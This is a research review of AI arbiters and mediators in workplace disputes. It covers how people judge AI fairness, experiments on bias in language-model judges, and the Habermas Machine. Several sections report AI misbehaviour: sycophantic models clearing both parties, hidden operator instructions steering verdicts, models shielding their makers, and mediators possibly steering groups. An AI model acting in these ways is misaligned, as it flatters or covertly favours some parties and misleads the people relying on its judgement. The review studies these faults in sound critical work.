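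In an experiment where the decision had real but minor consequences, Choi and Chao had 218 students practise clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. They told some students that an AI would assess their performance and others that a research assistant would, then made everyone do five more rounds of practice, however well they had done. Students rated the AI's decision-making as fairer, and those who gave higher ratings tended to score better in the final round. Choi and Chao treat that score as a sign of willingness to put in effort after bad news, but it is a less direct measure of objection than a complaint or an appeal would be.

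In the same experiment, students thought the AI was more objective and less emotional than the assistant, and both beliefs were associated with higher fairness ratings. Only the belief that it lacked emotion was significantly linked, through fairness, to the final score. This result fits fairness heuristic theory, which holds that people judge an authority by whatever signs are easy to read. Karl can know that a decision-maker without feelings holds no grudge against him, even if he doesn't know how it weighed the chat log.

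None of these experiments tested whether people notice mistaken decisions. The scenarios gave participants little basis for working out who deserved the bonus, and the verdict on the dots did not depend on performance. Participants could report that a decision felt fair or acceptable, but they had no planted mistake to find. The results therefore concern only one part of scrutiny, which is whether people object to an unwelcome decision or go along with it.

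People's reactions may also depend on what they stand to lose. Choi and Chao discuss earlier research in which applicants reacted better to being accepted by a human than by an algorithm, but about equally to being rejected by either. They suggest that applicants hope to gain something, while the employees in their own scenarios could lose standing or resources they already had. This might reconcile the two sets of results, but the experiments did not test it. If it is right, people would react differently to an AI that refuses them a new privilege than to one that takes away a Saturday they already had free.

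It is also unclear whether the findings apply to conversational systems. Participants imagined a silent program that reviewed files, whereas recent AI mediators write to people and try to calm them. Choi and Chao point out that warmth could make an AI seem less unemotional, and therefore less fair. They also expect a lack of emotion to be less of an advantage in mediation, where understanding the parties' feelings is part of the job.

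### How much does a reminder of bias change?

In the last of the six experiments, Choi and Chao tested whether people would stop favouring AI after learning that it can be biased. All 1,092 participants imagined losing the dispute over the bonus. The decider was an HR manager, an AI system, or an AI system with a short explanation that algorithms learn from past human decisions and can reproduce the biases in them. This time the manager and the AI worked from the same company manuals, so neither had more information.

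Choi and Chao report that participants rated the AI as fairer than the manager, but when the AI came with a reminder about bias, its rating did not differ significantly from the manager's. They conclude that highlighting bias can weaken the "fairness halo" around AI. This conclusion is less secure because they also found no significant difference between the ratings of the AI with and without the reminder.

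Choi and Chao report the same coefficient, 0.01, and the same *p*-value when they compare the reminded group with the manager and when they compare it with the ordinary AI. This is because they coded the three groups so that each coefficient measures how far a group lies from the average of all three, not from another group. The ordinary AI therefore scored 0.14 points above the average, the AI with the reminder 0.01 above it, and the manager 0.15 below it.

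The AI's advantage over the manager was therefore small, about 0.29 points on the seven-point scale without the reminder and about 0.16 with it. The 0.13-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance in a sample of this size. A reminder may help, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does. The experiment also measured only whether people thought the decision was fair, not whether the reminder made them better at spotting a biased ruling.

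Earlier research gives the idea some support. Choi and Chao describe a finding that people who expected discrimination preferred to have an algorithm evaluate them, but no longer did after learning that algorithms train on past human judgements. One result is about which decider people choose, and the other is about how they react to losing.

### Less outrage at the same discrimination

People who discover that a decision-maker is biased might still react less strongly if it is a machine. Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit. They argue that outrage depends partly on motive. People who see a manager mark women down tend to infer that the manager dislikes women, but they find it harder to attribute dislike to a program.

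The main test used the company that hired almost no women, with 770 participants in the final analysis. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when a human had done the screening and 61 when an algorithm had (*d* = 0.42). Participants also attributed less prejudice to the algorithm, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. Five further studies, covering discrimination by race, age and gender, all found less outrage at algorithms, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best estimate for the general public.

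An average of 61 out of 100 is still considerable outrage. The deficit also shrank or vanished when Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company. Before hearing of any discrimination, people were angrier at a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants (24 out of 100) than at one that used an HR specialist (11). After hearing of it, their anger rose to 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist, and the difference was no longer significant. Anger rose less with the algorithm, but only because it had started higher. In a separate study, participants who judged two companies together blamed the one with the algorithm slightly less. They also gave it less credit when its algorithm favoured women.

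Anger matters to a team mainly if it leads someone to act, and the evidence is mixed on whether people demand less action when an algorithm is biased than when a person is. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies. Those judging a biased algorithm were somewhat less outraged than those judging a biased colleague (6.2 against 6.6 on a seven-point scale). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted the company to apologise, investigate itself or hire more women, or in whether they thought it should get rid of the algorithm or colleague. In another study, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had.

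In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) studied decisions that produce unequal outcomes for different groups, where bias is one possible explanation. People were less inclined to see bias when an algorithm had made the decisions, because they assumed that an algorithm ignores individual differences and so treats everyone equally. They were then less willing to act against the possible discrimination and more inclined to endorse stereotypes about the disadvantaged group, since a neutral decision-maker would mean that the group's poor results had another cause. Members of stigmatised groups also saw algorithms as less biased, so a team can't count on the people an arbiter disadvantages to be the first to complain.

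Bonezzi and Ostinelli's study comes closer to testing whether people detect bias than the outrage studies do, because its participants had to interpret a disparity themselves. Bigman and colleagues told their participants that the screener had rated women lower. In Bonezzi and Ostinelli's study, the belief that algorithms are neutral affected how people interpreted the disparity. If an AI arbiter ruled against junior staff in most disputes, colleagues could reason the same way and conclude that the juniors must usually be in the wrong.

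The outrage deficit was larger among Norwegian employees who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI, while those who rated their knowledge as low showed no gap between their reactions to the human and the algorithm. The sample was small and employees assessed their own knowledge, but the result suggests that teaching staff how AI works in general may not have the same effect as telling them that a system can be biased. Participants were also angrier at a biased algorithm when its programmers were men at a company with a reputation for sexism. An employer with a poor reputation may therefore get less protection from outrage by installing an AI arbiter.

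Other studies have found the opposite pattern, so people evidently do not always see algorithms as innocent. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who attributed more sexist motivation to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. Bigman co-wrote both sets of studies, so a difference between rival laboratories is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The later result appeared as a conference poster with few details, so it is hard to say what changed.

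People can also retaliate without lodging a complaint. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, asked people to imagine that a restaurant's AI agent had discriminated against them. In a pilot test, their anger averaged 87 out of 100. In later experiments, people who had imagined the discrimination were more willing to take advantage of the AI agent, for example by saying nothing about a bill that was too low, and expected to feel less guilty about it. The study had no human waiter for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have been angrier at a person. But it suggests that a lack of formal objections to an AI arbiter is weak evidence that people accept it. For example, a colleague who thinks the ruling was unfair might work the Saturday shift without objecting but do very little.

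### When AI seems less fair, or no different

A system that treats everyone alike may also ignore the details of a case. Newman and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Claudy and colleagues, found that people considered hiring and layoff decisions less fair when an algorithm made them. People saw algorithms as reductive, unable to consider qualities that are hard to quantify or to put information in context. This is almost the opposite of what Choi and Chao found for some of the same kinds of workplace decision.

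Choi and Chao think one perceived trait can produce both reactions. People who believe a system ignores personal circumstances may call it unbiased or rigid, depending on whether their own circumstances seem relevant. In the Saturday dispute, Ines relies on a plain agreement to swap shifts and might welcome an arbiter that sticks to the record. Karl relies on a condition and on how the two of them usually talk, so he has more reason to fear that a program will misunderstand what they meant.

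Bigman and colleagues also measured perceived fairness, using questions adapted from Newman's study, and found no significant difference between the algorithm and the human. They asked after revealing the discrimination, when both scored around 20 out of 100. Once people know that a procedure is biased, who made the decision may make little further difference to how fair they think it is. Ötting and Maier (2018), also summarised by Claudy and colleagues, varied the fairness of the procedure directly. A fair procedure improved employees' attitudes and behaviour whether the decider was a human, a robot or a computer system.

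How researchers present the comparison also matters. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* (2026) describes two experiments in which participants judged whether an employee was justified in refusing to help a colleague who had repeatedly behaved selfishly towards others. People find this hard to judge, and most participants gave an answer close to neutral. They then saw a verdict from either a human or an AI manager that the refusal was good or bad, and rated how far they accepted it. Acceptance did not differ significantly between human and AI managers.

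In the second experiment, participants saw an AI manager and a human manager disagree about the refusal. Participants favoured the AI only when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. When the positions were reversed, they favoured neither manager. The researchers suggest that people may see a human's approval as endorsing revenge and an AI's approval as more like applying a rule, but they did not measure what motives participants inferred.

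These results count against a general preference for AI, which would have shown up in both arrangements. They also suggest caution about Claudy and colleagues' first study, which invited people to look for a contrast by asking them to place a human and an AI on a single scale. Comparison can't be the whole explanation, because each of Choi and Chao's participants saw only one decider and the losers still rated the AI as fairer. However, those participants had imagined losing something themselves, whereas participants in the moral judgement experiments were bystanders. People who lose have more reason to wonder whether the decider had something against them. In a team, the person an AI ruled against might therefore accept the decision more readily than if a manager had made it, while their colleagues might see no difference.

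### Who notices a biased recommender

To measure whether people detect a system's faults, researchers have to plant one and see who finds it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) did this in a simulated hiring task with 260 German-speaking participants. For each of two jobs, participants saw eight applicants' photos, names, ages, degrees and previous positions, along with scores from 0 to 100% that appeared to come from an algorithm. They could change any score and then say whether they were satisfied with the two finalists the system chose.

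The applicants came in pairs with equal qualifications. For half the participants, the system gave both applicants in a pair nearly the same score. For the other half, it scored applicants with Turkish names ten points below their German counterparts and never chose them as finalists. Afterwards, the researchers asked all participants whether the decisions had been biased in favour of German applicants.

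When asked directly whether the system was biased, 54 of the 130 people who worked with the biased system said yes (about 42%), as did 15 of the 130 who worked with the unbiased one (about 12%). The false alarms show that some people will report a bias when a researcher asks about it. The question probably also raised the number of correct answers, since it named the groups to think about, a hint that people reviewing an AI arbiter's rulings wouldn't get.

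Participants resisted the biased system a little, but did not necessarily recognise what was wrong with it. They changed its scores more than the control group did, and were dissatisfied with its finalists 60% of the time, compared with 50%. After subtracting the changes the control group made, their average changes to the Turkish and German applicants' scores together closed only about four points of the ten-point gap. Those who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. Participants may have fixed individual scores that looked wrong without seeing that the errors all went the same way.

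A team that reviews an AI arbiter one dispute at a time could have the same problem. Members might overturn a ruling that looks odd without noticing that the odd rulings usually go against part-time staff. Correcting individual rulings is useful, but it doesn't fix what causes them.

Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were also less likely to report the bias, though this explained only about 5% of the variation. Two other measures, positive feelings and stereotypes about Turkish managers, did not predict whether participants reported it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach connect the result to earlier research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general tendency to follow algorithms, but found that people followed an algorithm's negative advice more often when it concerned a member of an ethnic minority they stereotyped negatively. On this account, people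 sometimes accept a machine's judgment because it agrees with what they already thought, and its apparent neutrality gives them a respectable reason for accepting it.

More than half of the reviewers in the study failed to recognise a consistent bias, even though the evidence was on the screen and they could change the result. The study can't show that people check an algorithm less carefully than they would a human, because no participants received the same biased scores from a human recruiter. Most participants also had no experience in human resources, and professionals might do better. In a team, the reviewers also know the people involved, and colleagues who already think Karl unreliable may be the least likely to notice that the arbiter keeps ruling against him.

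## How impartial are AI arbiters in fact?

Researchers can measure an arbiter's partiality without knowing who deserved to win. They change a detail irrelevant to the merits, such as whose statement comes first, and run the same dispute again. If the verdict consistently changes with that detail, the arbiter is partial. This method works well for software because a program can judge a case twice with no memory of the first time, which a human arbiter can't do.

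Most measurements of AI impartiality come from tests of language models as judges, in which a model reads two texts and picks the better one. AI developers use such judges to grade chatbots' answers. Fewer studies use disputes, and very few use anything like a quarrel between colleagues, so the exact figures may not apply to a team's arbiter.

### The order of the parties

A language model reads a dispute as one continuous text, so one party's account has to come first. Most models interpret each passage in light of the text before it, so the first account affects how they interpret the second, but not the reverse. In principle, this could help either party, since the first account can shape how the model interprets the dispute and the second is the last one it reads.

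The usual check is a swap test. Suppose a team runs 100 past disputes through its arbiter twice, reversing the order of the parties the second time, and gets these invented results:

| Outcome of the two runs | Disputes (invented) |
|---|---|
| The same party wins both times | 84 |
| Whoever comes first wins both times | 13 |
| Whoever comes second wins both times | 3 |

In 84 disputes, the verdict stayed the same when the speaking order was swapped, and in the other 16 it changed. Of those 16, the first speaker won both runs in 13 and the second speaker won both in 3, a net tilt of 10 in 100 towards the first speaker. Across all 200 runs, the first speaker won 110, or 55%.

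The tilt and the number of changed verdicts measure different faults. If each position had won eight of those 16 disputes, the tilt would be zero, but 16 verdicts would still have changed. Such an arbiter favours neither position overall, yet Karl could lose his Saturday because of where his statement stood in the file. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of judge models, makes the same distinction and reports that position matters most when the two sides are close in quality. This is a problem for arbiters, because colleagues can often settle the obvious cases themselves, leaving the close ones to the arbiter.

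*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judge models in several languages, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The verdict stayed the same in only 64.8% of comparisons. In 15.0%, the judge chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 4.2%, whichever came second. The rest presumably changed in some other way, such as from a win to a tie. Two small, older models had the strongest position bias, so the average probably overstates the bias of the best current models.

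Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed with one another. Language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups (models with particular reasoning settings) chose a winner. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up. The 58% came from GPT-5-nano, a small model, on its minimal reasoning setting. It changed its verdict about as often as a coin toss would, even though it picked the first party 51% of the time and so had almost no overall bias towards either position.

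Suttle and Lillis's figures show a statistically significant bias in seven set-ups, two towards the first party and five towards the second. They count an eighth, a version of Gemini, but it picked the first party in only 51% of trials. *BayesJudge* (2026) also found models favouring the second position, by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no bias, while Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever text came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first only once. A team that switches its arbiter to a different model could therefore reverse the bias without noticing.

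People are also swayed by speaking order. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

### What the swap test misses

A model can answer the same question differently when asked again, so some verdicts that change when the order of the two sides is swapped would have changed anyway. A careful team would also run each dispute twice in the same order to see how often the verdict changes without a swap.

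Suttle and Lillis made a rough version of this check by asking the models to decide each case repeatedly without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs should differ in at most about 6% of cases. Reversing the parties changed its verdict in 18% of cases, so the order evidently mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same setting, gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so identical runs could differ in up to 15% of cases. Reversing the parties changed only 11% of its verdicts, and those changes may be due to chance.

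*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a judge model reads its scoring criteria affects its scores. An arbiter told to consider "the written rule, past practice and hardship" might rule differently if hardship came first, and swapping the order of the parties would not reveal this.

The swap test's largest gap is that it can't detect bias for or against a particular party. If an arbiter favours Ines because of her name, her seniority or how she writes, she wins in both orders and her dispute counts among the 84. An arbiter that always ruled for the senior colleague, or always for the wrong side, would pass the test perfectly.

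### Names and groups

To test for group bias, researchers change who the parties appear to be and keep everything else the same. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, varying the genders of the writer and the other person, and four models then judged the writer.

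Switching one person's gender changed 5% to 19% of verdicts. Some of these changes were due to chance, but chance should favour men and women equally, and 64% to 73% of the changes favoured women. The net shift towards women was 1.7 to 5.2 verdicts per 100 comparisons.

The other person's gender affected the models' verdicts more than the writer's did. Making the writer a woman lowered the odds that the writer was blamed by between 9% and 52%, while making the other person a woman raised them by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2. In one example, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted the degree would justify the rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman. An audit that changed only the writer's gender would miss most of this bias.

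The models also rated female counterparts as more sympathetic, more reasonable and more harmed than male ones. In most of the models, these ratings rose more when the verdict changed, but that doesn't prove that sympathy caused the change. Psychologists have long found a similar tendency in people, and models may have learned it from human writing. No people judged the rewritten posts in the study, so we can't tell from it whether the models are more biased than human readers.

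Many of the posts concern couples, but the other person's gender still had an effect when Sharma and colleagues looked only at quarrels outside romantic relationships. In those quarrels, the odds of blame were roughly two to four times as high when the other person was female. They kept only posts on which at least 70% of readers agreed, and gender could matter more in closer cases.

Status can have a similar influence. *Power Echoes* (2026) studied people moderating online conflicts between unequal parties. The moderators tended to favour the more powerful party, even when an AI system gave them suggestions. The suggestions strengthened this bias in one condition and reduced it in others, for example by redirecting moderators to the points in dispute when one party's expert knowledge had confused them.

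The label on a text can change how an AI judges it. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label attributed it to a rival model, while Gemini scored a text on another subject 0.28 points lower under a rival's label. These effects varied widely between documents, so a team couldn't correct for them by adjusting every score by a fixed amount.

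### Text that reads like the model's own

If Ines drafts her statement with a chatbot and Karl writes his himself, an AI arbiter may favour Ines. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that language models often prefer text written by language models.

This is probably because judge models favour familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that they favour text with low perplexity in general, meaning text whose words the model can easily predict, and so may choose what sounds familiar over what is more accurate. It also cites studies in which models gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data, which could matter in a multilingual team.

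A model's preference for its own text can extend to text by related models. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judge favoured a related model's text by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of the twelve such pairings tested. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for answers by GPT-4. If this pattern holds for disputes, Ines would gain more from using a chatbot made by the same company as the arbiter.

Length is only part of the explanation. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons on average, but people chose it in 60.2%, so humans share most of that preference. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers favoured research papers written by language models even though those papers were shorter than the human-written ones. The machine-written papers also had a more varied vocabulary and longer words, either of which might have contributed to the preference.

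Models and people differ more clearly in how they respond to formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 30 pairs of texts in which one version used markdown, the simple code that produces headings and bullet points. Two human readers preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five judge models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the readers did. The sample is small, but the comparison helps rule out the defence that the models were just rewarding readability.

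A polished statement can fairly have some advantage, since an arbiter can judge better when it understands the case. But if Karl's plain message contains the same evidence as Ines's formatted one, the formatting shouldn't decide who works on Saturday.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

Colleagues often consult an AI assistant before anyone proposes an arbiter. Suppose Ines and Karl each describe the Saturday swap to their own assistant. Ines's assistant says that she was entitled to rely on a promise, and Karl's says that he needn't keep a bargain the other side has broken. Both replies are reasonable given the account each assistant was given. Ines and Karl then come to Monday's meeting with what looks like an impartial second opinion in their own favour.

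Missing information would cause some of this even if the assistant were perfectly frank, but sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users, makes it worse. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people often prefer agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) describes social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people try to maintain in front of others.

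*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) measured how often a model clears both sides of a conflict. It used 1,000 conflicts from the same Reddit forum, each told once by each party. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to spend an evening with colleagues. A model that cleared the teenager in one conversation and the mother in another counted as sycophantic.

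Klem and Peters tested each model through the consumer app and through the interface that software developers use:

| Model | Cleared both sides, consumer app | Cleared both sides, developer access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |

The results differ between the columns, so testing a model one way may not show how it will behave when used another way. Consumer apps add their own instructions, often to make the model warmer, which may explain the differences, but Klem and Peters could not establish the cause.

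The measure is imperfect evidence of favouritism, because in some quarrels nobody is at fault, and a model that excused everyone would score badly without favouring the person speaking. One of the models in Sharma and colleagues' study cleared about 96% of writers. The difference between favouring the speaker and excusing everyone matters little for Ines and Karl, since either kind of model would tell them both that they had done nothing wrong.

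This kind of reassurance affects how people behave in a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on the study's scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Mediating between two colleagues may be harder if each has already discussed the dispute with a sycophantic model.

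Developers can train a model to push back, but *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that such a model may start criticising users who did nothing wrong.

Suttle and Lillis think that hearing both parties together largely removes an arbiter's tendency to please the user, because there is no single user to please. Their evidence comes from a one-sided version of their experiment, in which models first decided a case without hearing any arguments and then received an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, changed its answer in 11% of trials when the argument came with a fresh question and in 55% when it came as a user's reply to the original answer. For GPT-5.1 on its medium setting, the rate was lower when the argument came as a reply (11%) than when it came with a fresh question (17%).

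Some arbiters may therefore reverse a ruling if the loser can continue the conversation alone. Private sessions could cause a similar problem, because a mediator that questions each member separately, as Spritz did with the students, has several one-sided conversations and might encourage each person in turn.

### Whose instructions does the arbiter follow?

A model with no leaning of its own can still favour one side if someone has instructed it to. Operators, the businesses that build a product on a model or deploy it, usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions it receives before the conversation starts. *AISPA* (2026) points out that users can't see these instructions, and that they can turn a well-behaved model against users' interests. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) explains that system prompts also take precedence over what users type.

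The LLMediator prototype illustrates how a small instruction can make an AI mediator less impartial. Westermann and colleagues let the human mediator add to GPT-4's standing instruction to remain neutral. In a dispute over a camera that arrived broken, the mediator could tell GPT-4 to explore how the seller had packed it, and GPT-4 would work the question into its message. The question may be fair, but it puts the seller on the defensive, and the parties would see only a message that appeared to come from a neutral mediator.

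An employer could do the same with a rule that sounds even-handed, such as "when the evidence is unclear, keep to the published rota". The rota has Ines working on Saturday, so she would lose whenever the evidence about a shift trade was unclear, and the employer would avoid rearranging the shifts. The swap test would not detect the problem, because she would lose in either order.

Advertising research has measured how operators' interests affect a model's answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had a sponsored product to recommend. A short request from the user removed the sponsor's advantage in every model, except for harmful products. Shoppers who suspect a sponsor can make such a request, but a party to a workplace dispute may not know that the operator's interests are affecting the model's answers.

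The company that made the model may also have a stake in the outcome. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies more than those of other companies. This bias would rarely matter in a dispute over shifts, but it could matter in one over whether to renew the contract with the arbiter's supplier.

Human arbiters also work for people with interests. An HR manager takes instructions from the same employer, but everyone on the team knows who pays her and can ask what she was told.

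### Parties who learn what the arbiter likes

An arbiter can also favor the party that is better at writing for it. Suttle and Lillis measured this effect using four language models of different ability as advocates. Each model argued both sides of the cases, so the better advocates did not also have better cases. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

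An arbiter needs to be open to persuasion, or it would have no reason to hear arguments, and better advocates may notice points that others miss. Suttle and Lillis gave one of two copies of the same advocate the arguments from the original court case, and that copy won all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin. Content therefore had some influence, but the difference in skill between advocates mattered much more.

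Human judges also respond to good advocates. But a team may bring dozens of disputes to the same arbiter, and frequent users can learn what it responds to, while a new colleague starts without that knowledge. Any preference for a certain style then gives an advantage to those who have discovered it, so the arbiter might favour its regular users even if it judges every statement by the same standard.

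### Models and human mediators compared

Language models have mostly done well in tests as mediators, though the people they were compared with had little training. In an early test, *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 short disputes and compared GPT-4o's messages with messages by people. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated GPT-4o's message at least as good as the person's in 84% of disputes. The figure was at least 80% for every quality they rated, including impartiality.

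The people in that test were the researchers themselves, and none had mediation experience. They sometimes assigned blame or told one party what to do, which mediators normally avoid. When one person refused to delete an embarrassing photograph of another, the human wrote that keeping it was illegal, while GPT-4o suggested choosing a picture both of them liked. The ratings also measured only how impartial the messages seemed, and the person in the photograph might well have preferred the human's answer.

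More recently, researchers have tested models in live or simulated conversations. Hale and Gratch ran 164 disputes in which a person played a seller arguing with a buyer over a basketball jersey. GPT-5 models mediated 55 of them, novices recruited online mediated 50, and the rest had no mediator. The AI mediators calmed the sellers better than the novices did and suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. A typical novice said that both sides would have to compromise, while the AI proposed a specific exchange of refunds and reviews.

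The parties failed to agree in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment did not test impartiality, and doing so would have been difficult because GPT-4o played every buyer. If the AI mediator was biased toward machine-written text, that would have helped the buyers and hurt the human sellers.

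*ProMediate* (2025) tested models as mediators in simulated negotiations with several parties and issues. The more socially skilled mediators improved how the negotiations went but did not consistently bring the parties closer to consensus. The paper left open whether the mediators treated some participants better because of their demographic group.

Most comparisons with professionals involve judges, and they concern a different task, which is predicting whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on software that makes these predictions, mostly with simple statistical formulas. Irrelevant things such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour can sway judges, whereas a formula treats the same inputs the same way every time. But judges can also consider things the formula leaves out, such as signs of remorse, and studies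 of which predicts better have had mixed results. Researchers can at least check these predictions against what defendants later did, but in a dispute like the one between Ines and Karl, there may be no later event that shows who was right.

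## Does an AI mediator or facilitator change what a group decides?

Mediators and facilitators can't impose a decision, but a group that relies on their summaries and proposals may decide differently than it would have alone. In experiments, AI systems in these roles have brought people's opinions closer together and changed how groups divide money. So far, there is little evidence that the groups made better decisions as a result.

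### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind built to find statements that people with different political views can all endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members don't talk to one another. Each deals with the machine in private, as people do when a human mediator visits them in separate rooms. A round takes about 15 minutes:

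1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft. The machine repeats the process to give the group several statements to consider.
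5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, selects any draft that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. If no draft does, it compares chains of head-to-head wins and scores each chain by its weakest win. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that would keep nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

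The choice of rule can change which draft is selected as the team's "common ground", even among rules that treat all members alike. Suppose five colleagues are discussing weekend duty and the machine has three drafts. Draft A gives parents first choice of weekends, draft B rotates weekends but lets parents swap, and draft C rotates them without exceptions. Three of the colleagues are parents and rank the drafts A, B, C. The other two rank them B, C, A. Draft A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the Schulze method selects it. A rule that awarded two points for a first place and one for a second would select B, by seven points to six. A rule designed to protect the least satisfied member would also select B, since nobody ranks it last.

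### What it did to people's opinions

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had no critique stage, so the result doesn't show how well they would have revised their statements after hearing objections.

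The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and members tended to prefer longer ones. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after adjusting for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's abstract calls the machine's statements more "unbiased", which is true only in the sense that raters thought them less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

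Members' own opinions changed too. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on either side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. After three rounds with the machine, agreement had risen by about eight points on average. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants said their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

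Reading other people's opinions did not produce this effect on its own. In another experiment, 372 people read and rated their fellow members' opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. Human mediators may produce the same convergence, since it also appeared in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement, but members in those rounds had also read the machine's statement.

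A mediator that aims for agreement might side with the majority. Tessler and colleagues tested this by placing opinions and group statements on a numerical scale between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the AI mediator's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%. After the critiques, the weight rose to 36%. Members still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

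The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The groups deliberated separately, so a shift shared by many of them could mean that they found the same arguments persuasive or that the machine pushed them all the same way.

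Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how often the machine's statements leaned towards one side and whether a group moved to that side. This is some evidence that the machine did not steer groups, but the test measured only which side a statement favoured. A mediator could also steer a group by presenting one side's reasons more persuasively. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was no unmediated assembly for comparison.

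AI help can improve a political discussion without changing opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on policy. Unlike this assistant, which helped one person with phrasing, the Habermas Machine writes a position for the whole group.

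### Objections to the Habermas Machine

In a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) raised concerns about the perceived objectivity of AI mediators. They argue that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the models. They call for research into how such perceptions affect outcomes. In the weekend-duty example, a colleague who believes that an algorithm has discovered the team's common ground may accept draft A without realising that an equally defensible rule would have chosen B.

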